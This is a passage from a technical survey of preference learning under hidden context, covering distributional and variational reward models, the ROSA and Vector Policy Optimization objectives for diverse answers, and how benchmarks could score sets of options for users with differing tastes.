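Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a person's answer but isn't an input to the learned reward, such as who the person is. They prove that when there is hidden context, an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward ranks options by *Borda count*, a quantity from voting theory. An option's Borda count is the average probability that a random user prefers it to another option. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally likely to come up.

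Take the earlier example, in which 60% of users are of type 1 and value A at 10, B at 9.5 and C at 3. The others value A and B at 2 and C at 9. If users make no mistakes and choose at random between options they value equally, the comparisons come out like this:

| Option | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 80% | 60% | 0.7 |
| B | 20% | – | 60% | 0.4 |
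| C | 40% | 40% | – | 0.4 |

The learned reward gives B and C the same score, but B adds nothing to a set that already contains A, while C adds 2.8.

The learned reward can also rank options wrongly for the population as a whole. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and could mention the Pell Grant, which is US aid for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility by reading about the grant, while the others gain 20. Mentioning it is worth 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 on average, but only 20% of users prefer an answer that mentions it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The comparisons don't show how large the gain is, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by expected utility from such data.

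When users are evenly split between two answers, a shared reward scores the answers about equally. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal answer and another who prefers a casual one, and says the shared reward satisfies neither. Showing both answers would satisfy both users, but the designer can't infer this from the equal scores, because two answers that everyone likes equally also get equal scores.

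How a robot trained on a single reward behaves depends on the task. In one experiment in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, a robot arm had to put a box in one of two places, depending on the user, and it chose a place at random. In a maze where users wanted different goals, the averaged reward led the agent to a goal that suited none of them.

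### A range of utilities for each option

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the model predict a range of utilities for each option instead of a single score. In one version, the range is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and

$$P(A\succ B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Training adjusts μ and σ until the formula predicts the users' answers as well as possible. More data doesn't shrink σ to zero, because it measures the effect of hidden context and not a shortage of comparisons.

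In a simple test, the options were numbers from 0 to 1. Every user valued an option below 0.8 at its number. An option above 0.8 was worth twice its number to half the users and nothing to the rest. The ordinary learned reward closely followed the Borda count, which ranks the option at 1 equal to the option at 0.45, even though half the users value the first at 2. The new method correctly gave options above 0.8 a wide range of possible rewards.

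The researchers also tested chatbot ratings in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about avoiding harm. The answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in utility for the helpfulness ratings and 77% for the harmlessness ratings, but 53% for the two combined. The researchers then scored each answer by the bottom of its range of utilities instead of the middle, and tried this on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward ranked the harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1% of these prompts, compared with 13.4% for the best version of the new method. Accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

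In that test, disagreement was a reason to avoid an answer. But when users have different tastes, an option that some love and others dislike may be the right one to include in a set. The designer can't tell from a wide range which situation applies.

The ranges also don't show which options suit the same people, and the formula treats the ranges for two options as independent. On that assumption, the set value would be 8.6 for A and B and 8.16 for A and C, so the designer would offer A and B. The true values are 6.8 for A and B and 9.6 for A and C, so A and C is the better pair. To choose it, the learner has to keep whole reward functions, each giving one kind of user's score for every option.

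### Finding the user's own reward

Variational preference learning keeps a reward function for each kind of user and then works out which one applies:

1. One neural network, the encoder, reads several comparisons by the same person and produces a probability distribution over a short list of numbers, z, that describes the person's tastes.
2. A second network scores each option given z. The Bradley-Terry formula turns these scores into predicted choices.
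3. Training adjusts both networks to predict the person's other answers, with a penalty that keeps the distribution of z close to a standard one.
4. A policy that takes z as an input trains on the rewards for many values of z.
5. A new user answers a few questions, the encoder estimates z, and the policy acts on it.

The training data must show which answers came from the same person. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) looks for a way to infer personal rewards without that information.

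The rewards for different values of z differed so much in scale that they disrupted policy training. The researchers therefore replaced each reward with the probability that the user would prefer the option to others in the data, which puts every user's scores between 0 and 1. This solves the training problem, but a student who urgently needs the Pell Grant and one who is slightly bored by it would get scores on the same scale.

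The method predicted preferences better than a shared reward did. In one test with chatbot answers, simulated users wanted either helpfulness or honesty, and the method saw two to eight of each user's choices. It predicted 76% of their choices correctly, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward and 50% for distributional preference learning. The test left out comparisons on which the users agreed, so a shared reward could hardly have done better than guessing. With four kinds of user and a smaller model, the method reached 61%, compared with about 53% for the others. In a simulated robot task, choosing the most informative questions gave the same performance with half as many questions.

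Later results are mixed. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that the best current reward models perform poorly at judging answers by an individual's preferences. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) adapts a reward model to a new user with about 50 examples. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) examines when differences among users help a learner identify each user's best recommendation.

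Even an accurate model of a user's reward may not lead to a good policy for that user. *To Go Far, Go Together* trained a reward for each of up to 100 simulated users, who wanted a robot to move at a particular speed and, in some tasks, with a particular energy use or height. Every reward predicted at least 90% of its user's choices, but training a policy from scratch on a user's reward often failed. For one user who wanted a high speed, satisfaction stayed at 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 after 3.2 million training steps.

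The paper's method, CurriPO, uses policies trained for some users as starting points for others. It keeps every policy it trains and tests each one under every user's reward. It then picks the user whose best available policy scores lowest, leaving out users whom no policy yet serves passably, and continues training from that best policy. At the end, each user gets whichever of the kept policies scores highest under their own reward. With 100 users and error-free answers, average satisfaction was:

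| Robot and preferences | Separate training for each user | Variational preference learning | CurriPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner: speed | 0.352 | 0.208 | 0.512 |
| Runner: speed and energy | 0.227 | 0.107 | 0.319 |
| Hopper: speed | 0.309 | 0.275 | 0.415 |
| Hopper: speed and height | 0.142 | 0.094 | 0.280 |

CurriPO also trained in 1.6 hours, compared with 22 for separate training. But a score of 1 means that the robot always moves exactly as the user wants, so even the best method left the average user far from satisfied. Because CurriPO keeps policies with different gaits, a designer could let each user try the three that score highest under the reward learned for that user, with no further training.

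### When one option is still not enough

A few consistent answers can make a set almost unnecessary. Suppose the user compares A with C, and each answer points to the correct type 90% of the time, independently of the others. If every answer points to type 1, the case for adding C quickly disappears:

| Answers pointing to type 1 | Probability of type 2 | Value added by C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 2.8 |
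| 1 | 6.9% | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.8% | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.006 |

The calculation assumes that every user is of type 1 or type 2. After a few answers, a user with different tastes would also seem to fit one of these types, and the system would wrongly assign that type a high probability. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* raises the same issue about users whose rewards lie outside the training data.

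Past answers are also less useful when a user's wishes change, as the film viewer's mood does. The system would have to ask again each evening, and it can do so quickly by showing one good film of each kind.

Some preferences form only when the user sees the options, so a reward inferred from the student's earlier answers about lodgings might give furniture no weight. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* describes a simple method in which a general model writes several answers and the user's personal reward model selects the best. Even with such a model, a designer can allow for preferences that form late by showing the user the top three answers, which would let them correct the model when it is wrong.

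### Rewarding the best of several answers

In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen and colleagues train a policy to cover several possible rewards at once. They call their family of objectives Randomized Objectives, Set Actions (ROSA). The main version is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y_1,\dots,y_n\sim\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\rho}\Big[\max_{1\le i\le n}R(y_i)\Big]$$

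The policy π gives n answers independently, and ρ is the distribution over possible rewards. For each possible reward R, only the best of the n answers counts. J is therefore the average set value of the answers, with possible rewards in place of user types.

The best policy for giving two independent answers from A, B and C chooses A 60% of the time, C 40% of the time and never B. It scores 7.92, compared with 6.8 for always giving A. This is below 9.6, the value of A and C together, because the two answers are the same 52% of the time. With five answers, the best score rises to about 9.39.

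Both averages are necessary. If there is only one reward, a policy that always gives the best answer gets the highest possible score, however many answers it gives. If there are several rewards but only one answer, the objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\bar R(y)\big]$$

where $\bar R(y)$ is the average of the possible rewards for y. This is a single reward again, and always giving the answer with the highest average maximises it. Combining the rewards in some other way, such as taking the lowest, doesn't help, because each answer still ends up with one number. Varied answers become necessary only when different rewards can each select a different answer from the same set.

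To train the policy, the program samples n answers and m reward functions and moves the policy's parameters θ in the direction

$$\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\max_{j}R_k(y_j)-\max_{j\ne i}R_k(y_j)\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i)$$

The last factor is the direction that makes answer $y_i$ more likely. The bracket is the answer's credit, meaning how much the best reward in the sample would fall without it. Suppose the sample is A, B and C:

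| Answer | Credit under type 1's reward | Credit under type 2's reward | Average credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 − 9.5 = 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 9 − 2 = 7 | 2.8 |

Ordinary training would use the average rewards (6.8, 6.5 and 5.4) and shift probability from C to A and B. With ROSA, C gets most of the credit because nothing else in the sample suits type 2. If the sample were A, A and C, neither copy of A would get any credit, since removing one would leave the other.

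Credit also disappears, and learning slows, when the sample is so large that it nearly always contains two copies of each best answer. GX-Chen and colleagues analyze the case where all the rewards are equally likely, and suggest sampling at least two answers but fewer than twice the number of reward functions. They also test a smoother version, in which answers other than the best still get some credit.

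### How ROSA treats rare tastes

GX-Chen and colleagues work out the best policy exactly for a simple case. Each possible reward gives 1 to a single answer and 0 to all others, and no two rewards give 1 to the same answer. If all the rewards are equally likely, the best policy gives each of these rewarded answers equally often, for any n of at least 2 and however rarely the model gave some of them before training. The KL-regularised objective instead preserves the reference model's ratio between equally good answers.

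If the probabilities differ, with $\rho_1$ the largest, the policy should give the favourite of reward i with probability

$$p_i=1-\frac{(k-1)\,\rho_i^{-1/(n-1)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\rho_j^{-1/(n-1)}}$$

Here k is the number of favourites the policy gives at all. It is the largest number for which $p_k$ is positive.

With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and two answers, the exponent is −1, so the three terms are 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67, 1/0.3 ≈ 3.33 and 1/0.1 = 10, which sum to 15. With k = 3, the last probability would be 1 − 2 × 10/15, which is negative. With k = 2, the sum is 5, and the probabilities are 1 − 1.67/5 = 2/3 and 1 − 3.33/5 = 1/3. The policy therefore never gives the answer that a tenth of users want.

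The objective here is the sum of $\rho_i\,(1-(1-p_i)^2)$, so a small increase in $p_i$ raises it at a rate of $2\rho_i(1-p_i)$. At the solution, this rate is 0.4 for each of the first two answers and 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 for the third, so moving probability to the third would lower the objective. If the third answer were worth more than 2 to the users who want it, the policy would include it, but comparisons alone don't show how much it is worth to them.

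Training with more answers has the same effect:

| Answers per sample | Reward with probability 0.6 | Reward with probability 0.3 | Reward with probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% |
| 3 | 58.6% | 41.4% | 0% |
| 4 | 50.9% | 38.2% | 10.9% |
| 8 | 41.1% | 35.0% | 23.9% |

A designer who plans to show each user two answers might also train with two, but this would lose the rarest taste. Training with eight would keep that taste but give common tastes less than their share.

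### Opposed users, long answers and unreliable judges

In the first experiment, a small network wrote sequences of whole numbers. One reward was 1 if all the numbers had the same parity as the last number of the prompt, −1 if none did, and 0 for a mixture. The other reward was the negative of the first, so their average was always zero. The network learned nothing from ordinary training, even with a bonus for diversity. When trained with ROSA, it satisfied a given reward about half the time with one answer, and produced both kinds of sequence as it gave more answers.

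The second experiment used Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, and a set of math problems. Each of the four rewards gave 1 for a correct answer within its own range of lengths, from under 400 characters to over 4,000. Ordinary training produced mostly answers of 400 to 1,600 characters. ROSA produced answers in all four ranges and was just as accurate.

GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that long answers can teach more, but their example of a long answer repeats the two steps of a simple calculation many times and adds general remarks about complex numbers. It has 4,245 characters, while the short answer gives the same steps in 196. The rewards specified length, so the model learned to vary it, whether or not anyone would find the longer answers helpful.

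In the third experiment, each mathematics problem had eight judges, and each judge rewarded answers that matched its own solution. Six, three or one of the eight judges had the correct solution, and the model wasn't told which. ROSA handled the wrong judges better than ordinary training did, and it also outperformed two cautious methods, one that used the lowest of the eight rewards and one that subtracted a penalty for disagreement.

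This result matters most to users who can check answers. If only one judge is right and all eight solutions differ, ROSA's best policy gives the correct solution an eighth of the time. A user who sees only one answer will usually get a wrong one, but seeing several helps a user who can recognise the correct solution.

### Do diversity bonuses rank policies wrongly?

Two common ways to increase variety are to add an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, and to multiply each answer's reward by how much the answer differs from the others. GX-Chen and colleagues object that both can rank a worse policy above a better one. Training may then move towards less accurate answers, even if the highest-scoring policy is a good one.

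The example has two good answers, each worth 1, and a bad one worth 0. In the table, the multiplied reward uses the chance that another answer differs, and the entropy bonus has a weight of 0.5. ROSA uses two answers and assumes that half the users want one of the good answers and half want the other.

| Policy | Average reward | Reward times difference | Reward plus entropy | ROSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
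| Always the same good answer | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Each good answer half the time | 1 | 0.50 | 1.35 | 0.75 |
| One good answer half the time, the bad one otherwise | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.375 |
| Each good answer 40% of the time, the bad one 20% | 0.8 | 0.48 | 1.33 | 0.64 |

Multiplying by difference ranks a policy that is wrong half the time above one that is always right. The entropy bonus does this only if its weight is above about 0.72. GX-Chen and colleagues claim that ROSA ranks such policies correctly.

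The last row complicates this claim. ROSA also ranks a policy that is wrong a fifth of the time above one that is always right, 0.64 to 0.50. This order is right if users see two answers, because 64% of them will find the one they want, compared with 50% under the other policy, but it is wrong if they see only one, because the higher-ranked policy then gives only 40% of them the answer they want.

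ROSA still has an advantage over both bonuses because, in this example, replacing some of the bad answers with good ones always raises ROSA's score but can lower the score with either bonus. To do this, ROSA needs extra information in the form of a reward distribution. A multiplied reward needs a measure of difference, and an entropy bonus needs neither.

### Writing the whole set at once

ROSA's answers are independent, so they often repeat each other. *Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) has the model write several answers in sequence, so each can depend on the earlier ones. In principle, such a model could always give A and then C, and reach the full 9.6.

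Their reward has several components, such as whether a computer program passes each of its tests. They draw random weights w for the components, with every possible division equally likely, and score the set S by

$$\mathbb{E}_{w}\Big[\max_{y\in S}\;w^{\top}r(y)\Big]$$

where r(y) lists the components for answer y, and $w^{\top}r(y)$ is their weighted sum. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this is ROSA's objective with one particular reward distribution. They also list the costs of writing answers in sequence. The model must follow a fixed format, large sets require very long outputs, and every answer in a set gets the same credit.

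The researchers trained models with three answers per set and tested each part of the method separately. In the maze, a route can't collect all the gold and diamonds, avoid lava and also reach the exit. In MuSiQue, a reading test, the model has to combine facts from several paragraphs. The table gives the average score of the best of 3 or 30 answers, using one fixed set of weights:

| Training | MuSiQue, best of 3 | MuSiQue, best of 30 | Maze, best of 3 | Maze, best of 30 |
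|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.310 | 0.423 | 0.341 | 0.714 |
| Fixed weights, one answer | 0.711 | 0.728 | 0.432 | 0.432 |
| Random weights, one answer | 0.712 | 0.728 | 0.414 | 0.432 |
| Fixed weights, several answers in sequence | 0.599 | 0.633 | 0.420 | 0.436 |
| Fixed weights, best of several separate answers | 0.757 | 0.802 | 0.526 | 0.577 |
| Vector Policy Optimization | 0.742 | 0.832 | 0.512 | 0.593 |

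Randomizing the weights alone made almost no difference, and generating several answers in sequence improved the score little, if at all, unless the weights also varied. This agrees with the theory behind ROSA. But rewarding the best of several separate answers under fixed weights scored nearly as well as the full method, and slightly better with three answers. Training on one reward can therefore preserve useful variety, even though the objective doesn't require it.

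With 30 attempts at the maze, the untrained model beat every trained one. Training made a typical attempt better but removed some of the best routes.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues use variety to find better solutions under weights they already know, as Driss and colleagues do with PB². They don't test whether users with different priorities find what they want. On programming problems, ordinary training did better when the model had one attempt, but their method overtook it when the model had more. Their method didn't beat the others on chatbot answers scored for five qualities, because the five scores nearly always agreed. A designer who wants answers for different tastes needs to score qualities on which good answers differ.

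They also tried giving the model the weights as an input, so that a user's priorities could determine the answer. In the maze, the model learned to ignore the weights and scored 0.205 regardless of their values. Personalized policies that take a user description as input could fail in the same way.

A weighted sum can also rule out a balanced option. Suppose one laptop scores 1 for speed and 0 for battery life, another scores the reverse, and a third scores 0.45 for both. For any weights that add up to 1, one of the extreme laptops has a total of at least 0.5, so the balanced one, with 0.45, never ranks first. Someone who needs a reasonable amount of both would still choose the balanced laptop.

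### Where the reward distribution comes from

In the ROSA experiments, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues chose the possible rewards themselves. They took the reward components from each task and treated all weights as equally likely. This default is convenient, but it isn't based on anyone's measured priorities, so a designer serving real users would have to learn the distribution of weights.

A simple approach is to train several copies of a reward network on the same comparisons, as Christiano and colleagues did to choose their questions. But if the comparisons come from a mixed population, more data would bring the copies closer to the same Borda ranking, so their disagreement reflects a lack of data rather than different tastes. Variational preference learning is more suitable because each value of z gives a whole reward function. A designer could sample values of z, train with ROSA on the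 resulting rewards, and narrow the distribution as the user answers questions.

Wrong probabilities do less harm than a missing reward. Suppose the designer thinks that 5% of users are of type 2, when the true figure is 40%. ROSA with two answers would then give A 95% of the time, and its true value would fall from 7.92 to 7.06. If the designer leaves out type 2 altogether, the policy always gives A, and its true value is 6.8. A designer who chooses a pair of answers directly would still offer A and C with the 5% estimate, and would get the full 9.6.

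The distribution can also include a reward that no user has. Suppose the reward with probability 0.1 in the earlier table comes from a faulty network that overrates unreadable text. ROSA would ignore it with two answers per sample, but with four, about 11% of the model's answers would be unreadable. The larger sample therefore preserves rare errors as well as rare tastes. For a user who sees several answers, the error wastes a place in the set, but a user who sees only one may get the unreadable text. Several comparisons from the same person can help to distinguish a real taste from a random mistake, because the taste shows up again in that person's later choices and the mistake usually doesn't.

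## How could a benchmark score a set of options?

A system that offers both A and C serves both types of user, but adding C doesn't raise its normalised return. Other measures can score several options at once, but most of them score every option with the same reward, so they can't show whether the options suit different people or all suit the same ones.

### Five existing measures

The usual score for a quality-diversity method, which Ding and colleagues also use, adds up the performance of the best option in each cell of the grid. Poor options add to the total, so a program that finds ten poor gaits with rewards of 200 each scores 2,000 and beats one that finds two excellent gaits with rewards of 950 and 940, which scores 1,890. The ranking also depends on where the reward's zero is set. If the designer subtracts 200 from every gait's reward, the ranking reverses, because the ten poor gaits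 now total 0 and the two excellent ones total 1,490.

A second measure is coverage of the high-reward region. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used it in *DRIFT* to test a way of training language models on answers that real users had complained about. For each of 50 prompts, they collected 128 answers from each method and placed them all on a two-dimensional map by meaning. They then calculated how densely the answers covered each point, giving more weight to answers with higher rewards. The densest fifth of the map was the high-reward region, and a method's coverage was the share of that region where its own answers met a density threshold. Their method covered more of the region than two other methods did, at both model sizes tested.

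This density depends on both how many answers there are and how much reward they have. Ninety answers with reward 0.5 in one part of the map outweigh ten answers with reward 1 in another, so the region can include common mediocre answers and leave out rare excellent ones. The region also covers a fifth of the map even if every answer is bad.

Tests of programming and mathematics often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

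$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose one model always repeats its first answer and is right on 60 problems out of 100. Its pass@10 is 60%. Another model varies its answers and has a 40% chance of being right on each attempt, so its pass@10 is over 99%. Here pass@k rewards variety because neither model is reliably right. A model that is reliably right can repeat the same answer every time and get a perfect score for any k, just as the objective of GX-Chen and colleagues doesn't require variety when there is only one reward. Guessing can also produce a high pass@k. Ten random guesses at a question with four choices include the right answer 94% of the time.

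A simpler approach is to group similar answers, as *NoveltyBench* does, and count the groups that contain a good one. A chatbot that compares time to a river four times, to a weaver once, and then writes nonsense has given two distinct useful answers. The count depends on who decides which answers are the same and which are good.

The fifth measure is for options with several scores, such as a laptop's speed and battery life. One option dominates another if it's better on every score, and the options that no other option dominates form the *Pareto front*. Cao, Shi and Shroff, in *Provably Efficient Multi-Objective Bandit Algorithms Under Preference-Centric Customization*, give the example of an expensive restaurant with excellent food and a cheap one with decent food. Both are on the front, but a diner who wants a cheap meal will be unhappy with the expensive one.

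The *hypervolume* of a set is the area, measured from a reference point, of all the score combinations that at least one of its options matches or beats. With three or more scores, it is a volume. In the earlier example, the two extreme laptops each score 1 on one quality and 0 on the other, and the balanced laptop scores 0.45 on both. Measured from zero, the extreme pair has a hypervolume of 0 and the balanced laptop has about 0.2. Measured from −1 on both scores, the pair has 3 and the balanced laptop has about 2.1. The designer's choice of reference point therefore determines which has the larger hypervolume.

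Applying all five measures to options A, B and C shows where the measures go wrong. In this table, A, B and C each have their own cell, an option is good if its average utility is at least 6, and the high-reward region is A and B. The hypervolume uses the two user types' utilities as its two scores and is measured from zero.

| Measure | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Summed quality | 13.3 | 12.2 |
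| Coverage | 100% | 50% |
| pass@2 | 100% | 100% |
| Distinct useful answers | 2 | 1 |
| Hypervolume | 20 | 41 |
| Set value | 6.8 | 9.6 |

The first four measures use each option's average utility, and none of them favours A and C. Hypervolume does, because it treats the utility for each type of user separately. But it doesn't depend on how common each type is, so A and C would still score 41 if only one user in a thousand were of type 2.

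### Tests with several right answers

Some benchmarks already allow more than one right answer. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests the reward models that supply a language model's learned reward. Most of its 1,865 prompts come with one good answer and three bad ones, and the reward model has to score the good one highest. A part called "Ties" has 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow".

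The Ties score combines two checks. The first is whether every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one. The second is whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Suppose a reward model gives red 5.0, green 4.6, blue 4.2 and the wrong answer, brown, 3.0. It passes both checks, because the gap of 1.2 between blue and brown is larger than the spread of 0.8 between red and blue. If it had given green 4.0 and blue 3.2, it would pass only the first check, because the spread would be 1.8 and the gap only 0.2.

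Malik and colleagues explain that the second check favours rewards that push a language model towards correct answers more strongly than towards one correct answer over another. But a reward model can pass both checks and still cause mode collapse. In their training runs, they used a KL penalty with a weight β of 0.05. With that penalty and the first set of scores above, a perfectly trained model that was equally likely to give either answer before training would answer "red" $e^{0.8/0.05}$, or almost nine million, times as often as "blue".

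The main results date from June 2025, and much stronger language models have come out since. The last row comes from *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), which tested much smaller reward models:

| Reward model | Average of all six parts | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit-llama3.1-70b | 80.5 | 90.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a judge | 79.5 | 81.1 |
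| Claude Opus 4, as a judge | 76.5 | 83.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as a judge | 75.4 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, standard training | 22.4 | 5.5 |

The model with the best average score is nearly ten points behind the top model on Ties. Larger models seem to do much better on Ties. When Malik and colleagues trained reward models on the same data, one with 8 billion parameters scored 76.4 on Ties and one with 70 billion scored 88.3. In the 2026 tests, no model with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters scored above 12.5 on Ties, whichever method was used to train it, although one scored 70.9 on recognising off-topic answers.

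Newer results are hard to compare with these. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out Ties because it doesn't fit the paper's test method. *VERA* (2026) keeps the prompts but has its judges pick answers instead of scoring them, which removes the margins. It warns that its Ties results aren't comparable with published ones. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling*, an undated results page, lists 188 tested systems and marks RewardBench 2 as not yet saturated.

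Malik and colleagues also checked whether scores on the benchmark predict how useful a reward model is in practice. They had each of 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers on a range of standard tasks. The overall benchmark score correlated with the results at 0.87, but the Ties score correlated less strongly. That's unsurprising, because a reward model that picks one answer out of 16 gains nothing from treating several correct answers alike.

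Ties could help a designer choose a reward for training a system that offers several options, but it doesn't test the system itself. The correct answers in Ties are also interchangeable, so no user prefers green to red.

*Benchmarking LLM Next-Step Recommendations with Knowledge Space Theory* (2026) tests whether a language model can produce a complete set. Knowledge space theory describes which skills a learner must have before starting on others, and the model has to list every step the learner could take next. Its answer counts as correct under exact-set accuracy only if it contains all of these admissible steps and nothing else. A model that lists only three of four admissible steps fails on this measure. Its recall is 75%, and its precision is 100% because every step it listed was admissible.

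Current models do well on this test with the right prompt. Claude Fable 5 had the highest accuracy under the first of four prompts. Under the third, three other models recovered every set, and under the fourth, four models scored 100%. The benchmark has no overall utility score and treats admissible steps alike, so leaving out a step that nobody would choose counts against a model as much as leaving out the learner's favourite.

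Another recent test, *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), checks whether a model asks a question when it should before recommending anything. The model can choose a flat for a resident or ask the resident to compare two flats. One version shows the model four complete replies, exactly one of which is correct. In one item, two of the replies choose a flat and the other two ask different questions. However, the resident never chooses from a list of flats.

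### One change to the familiar score

A benchmark with a single hidden reward needs only a small change to give credit for useful alternatives. The design below is this reference's own construction, though it may have precedents. For each simulated user:

1. The benchmark draws a hidden reward from a reward distribution.
2. The system asks up to q preference questions, and a simulated teacher answers them according to that reward.
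3. The system offers k options.
4. The benchmark takes the reward of the best option offered and divides it by the highest reward that user could have got from any option.

The score is the average over N users:

$$\text{score}=\frac1N\sum_{u=1}^{N}\frac{\max_{x\in S_u}R_u(x)}{\max_{x\in X}R_u(x)}$$

Here $R_u$ is user u's hidden reward, $S_u$ is the set the system offers that user, and X contains everything it could have offered. With one hidden reward and k = 1, the score is the normalised return, except that B-Pref divides by the return of a trained robot.

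The top of the fraction is the quantity that GX-Chen and colleagues average in their training objective. The bottom uses the same standard as Cao and colleagues, who measure each user's loss against that user's own best option. Their system recommends one option at a time. They prove that if at least two options on the Pareto front conflict, any method that ignores users' preferences will leave some users with losses that grow in proportion to the number of recommendations.

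In the example with A, B and C, A gives type 1 users all of their best attainable utility and type 2 users 2/9 of theirs. Offering A and B therefore scores

$$0.6\times\frac{10}{10}+0.4\times\frac{2}{9}\approx0.69$$

A alone gets the same score, and A and C score 1.

Asking a question can sometimes replace offering a second option. If the system can offer only one option but can first ask the user to compare A with C, an accurate answer is enough for a score of 1. If answers are wrong 10% of the time and errors are independent, the score is 0.93 after one question and 0.98 after three. A benchmark should therefore report results for several combinations of q, the number of questions, and k, the number of options, because systems that ask good questions would rank highest when k is small and systems that build good sets would rank highest when q is small.

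The ratio makes sense only if zero reward is a meaningful baseline. In the 2D Navigation task, for example, all returns are negative, so if the best attainable return is −100, a worse return of −126 gives a ratio of 1.26. The benchmark can avoid this by subtracting the average reward of a randomly chosen option from both the numerator and the denominator, much as Shin and colleagues gave a random policy a score of zero. The set of A and C then still scores 1, but the set of A and B scores only 0.4, because type 2 users would do better on average with a random option than with A or B.

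For robots, the denominator also takes a lot of training to estimate. A benchmark with 100 simulated users has to train a robot on each user's hidden reward to estimate the best attainable return. If that training fails, as it did for some users in *To Go Far, Go Together*, the denominator would be too low and the score too high.

### Who chooses the simulated users?

The advantage of offering C depends on how many users want it. If type 2 users made up 5% of the population instead of 40%, the pair A and B would score 0.96, and replacing B with C would add only 0.04. A team could make variety look valuable by simulating users with very different tastes, or favor a method that produces a single option by making the users' tastes nearly identical.

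Researchers could instead estimate the distribution from real people's choices, but they'd need many more people than most studies have had. Three of the ten users who taught Bıyık and Sadigh's throwing robot preferred the red basket. With such a small sample, the share in the wider population could plausibly be from about 7% to 65%. If the share of type 2 users were equally uncertain, the score for A and B could be from 0.49 to 0.95.

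Separate scores for each type of user avoid this problem. A and B score 1 for type 1 and 0.22 for type 2, whatever the share of each type, and readers can apply their own estimate of those shares. The organisers should also keep some of the simulated users' rewards secret. Otherwise, a team could work out the best fixed set in advance and offer it to everyone.

Dividing by each user's best reward also gives every user equal weight, however much is at stake for them. A benchmark for decisions with serious consequences would therefore need to measure users' losses on a common scale.

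### Charging for the user's time

If options cost nothing to inspect, a system can offer its whole catalogue and score 1. A fixed k prevents this, but it doesn't show whether a set of three is better than a set of two. Longer lists take more effort and can also put people off, so the benchmark could subtract a charge c for every option a user has to look at:

$$\text{net score}=\text{score}-c\times(\text{number of options inspected})$$

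With a penalty of c per option, A alone would have a net score of 0.69 − c, and A and C together would have 1 − 2c, so C is worth including if c is below about 0.31. The penalty should be much higher for gaits than for film titles.

Questions should carry the same penalty, because a user who compares two gaits has to try both. Asking a user to compare A with C and then recommending the winner requires two inspections, the same as offering A and C as a set. The two methods also score the same if users are as reliable when answering questions as when choosing from a set. If users pick the wrong option 10% of the time, both methods score 0.93 instead of 1. A benchmark that lets simulated users make mistakes in their answers but not in their final choice would therefore give sets an unfair advantage.

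### Why real people are still needed

Even if a benchmark draws many hidden rewards, it can't account for a concern that all of them leave out, such as how loud a gait is. Adding loudness to the rewards would fix that case, but concerns that the designers haven't thought of would still be missing. Only real people can point those out, as the residents of Longyearbyen did when they asked for options that the sliders didn't include.

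A good score may also fail to predict how well a system works in use, even when the benchmark measures the right thing. Malik and colleagues used 17 of their reward models to train a language model. Before this training, it averaged 54.1 on a set of standard tasks. The reward model with the highest RewardBench 2 score, 72.9, raised this average only to 54.5. Another, which scored 55.6 on the benchmark, raised it to 60.7. Malik and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to whether the reward model and the language model came from the same family, which the benchmark doesn't test.

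Researchers could check the proposed score in a similar way. They would rank several systems with simulated users, let real people choose from the sets those systems offer, and see whether those people's satisfaction after use gives the same ranking. Participants should also be able to reject every option and explain why. If several wearers turn down all three gaits because the motors are too loud, the designer can include motor loudness in the next version's hidden rewards.
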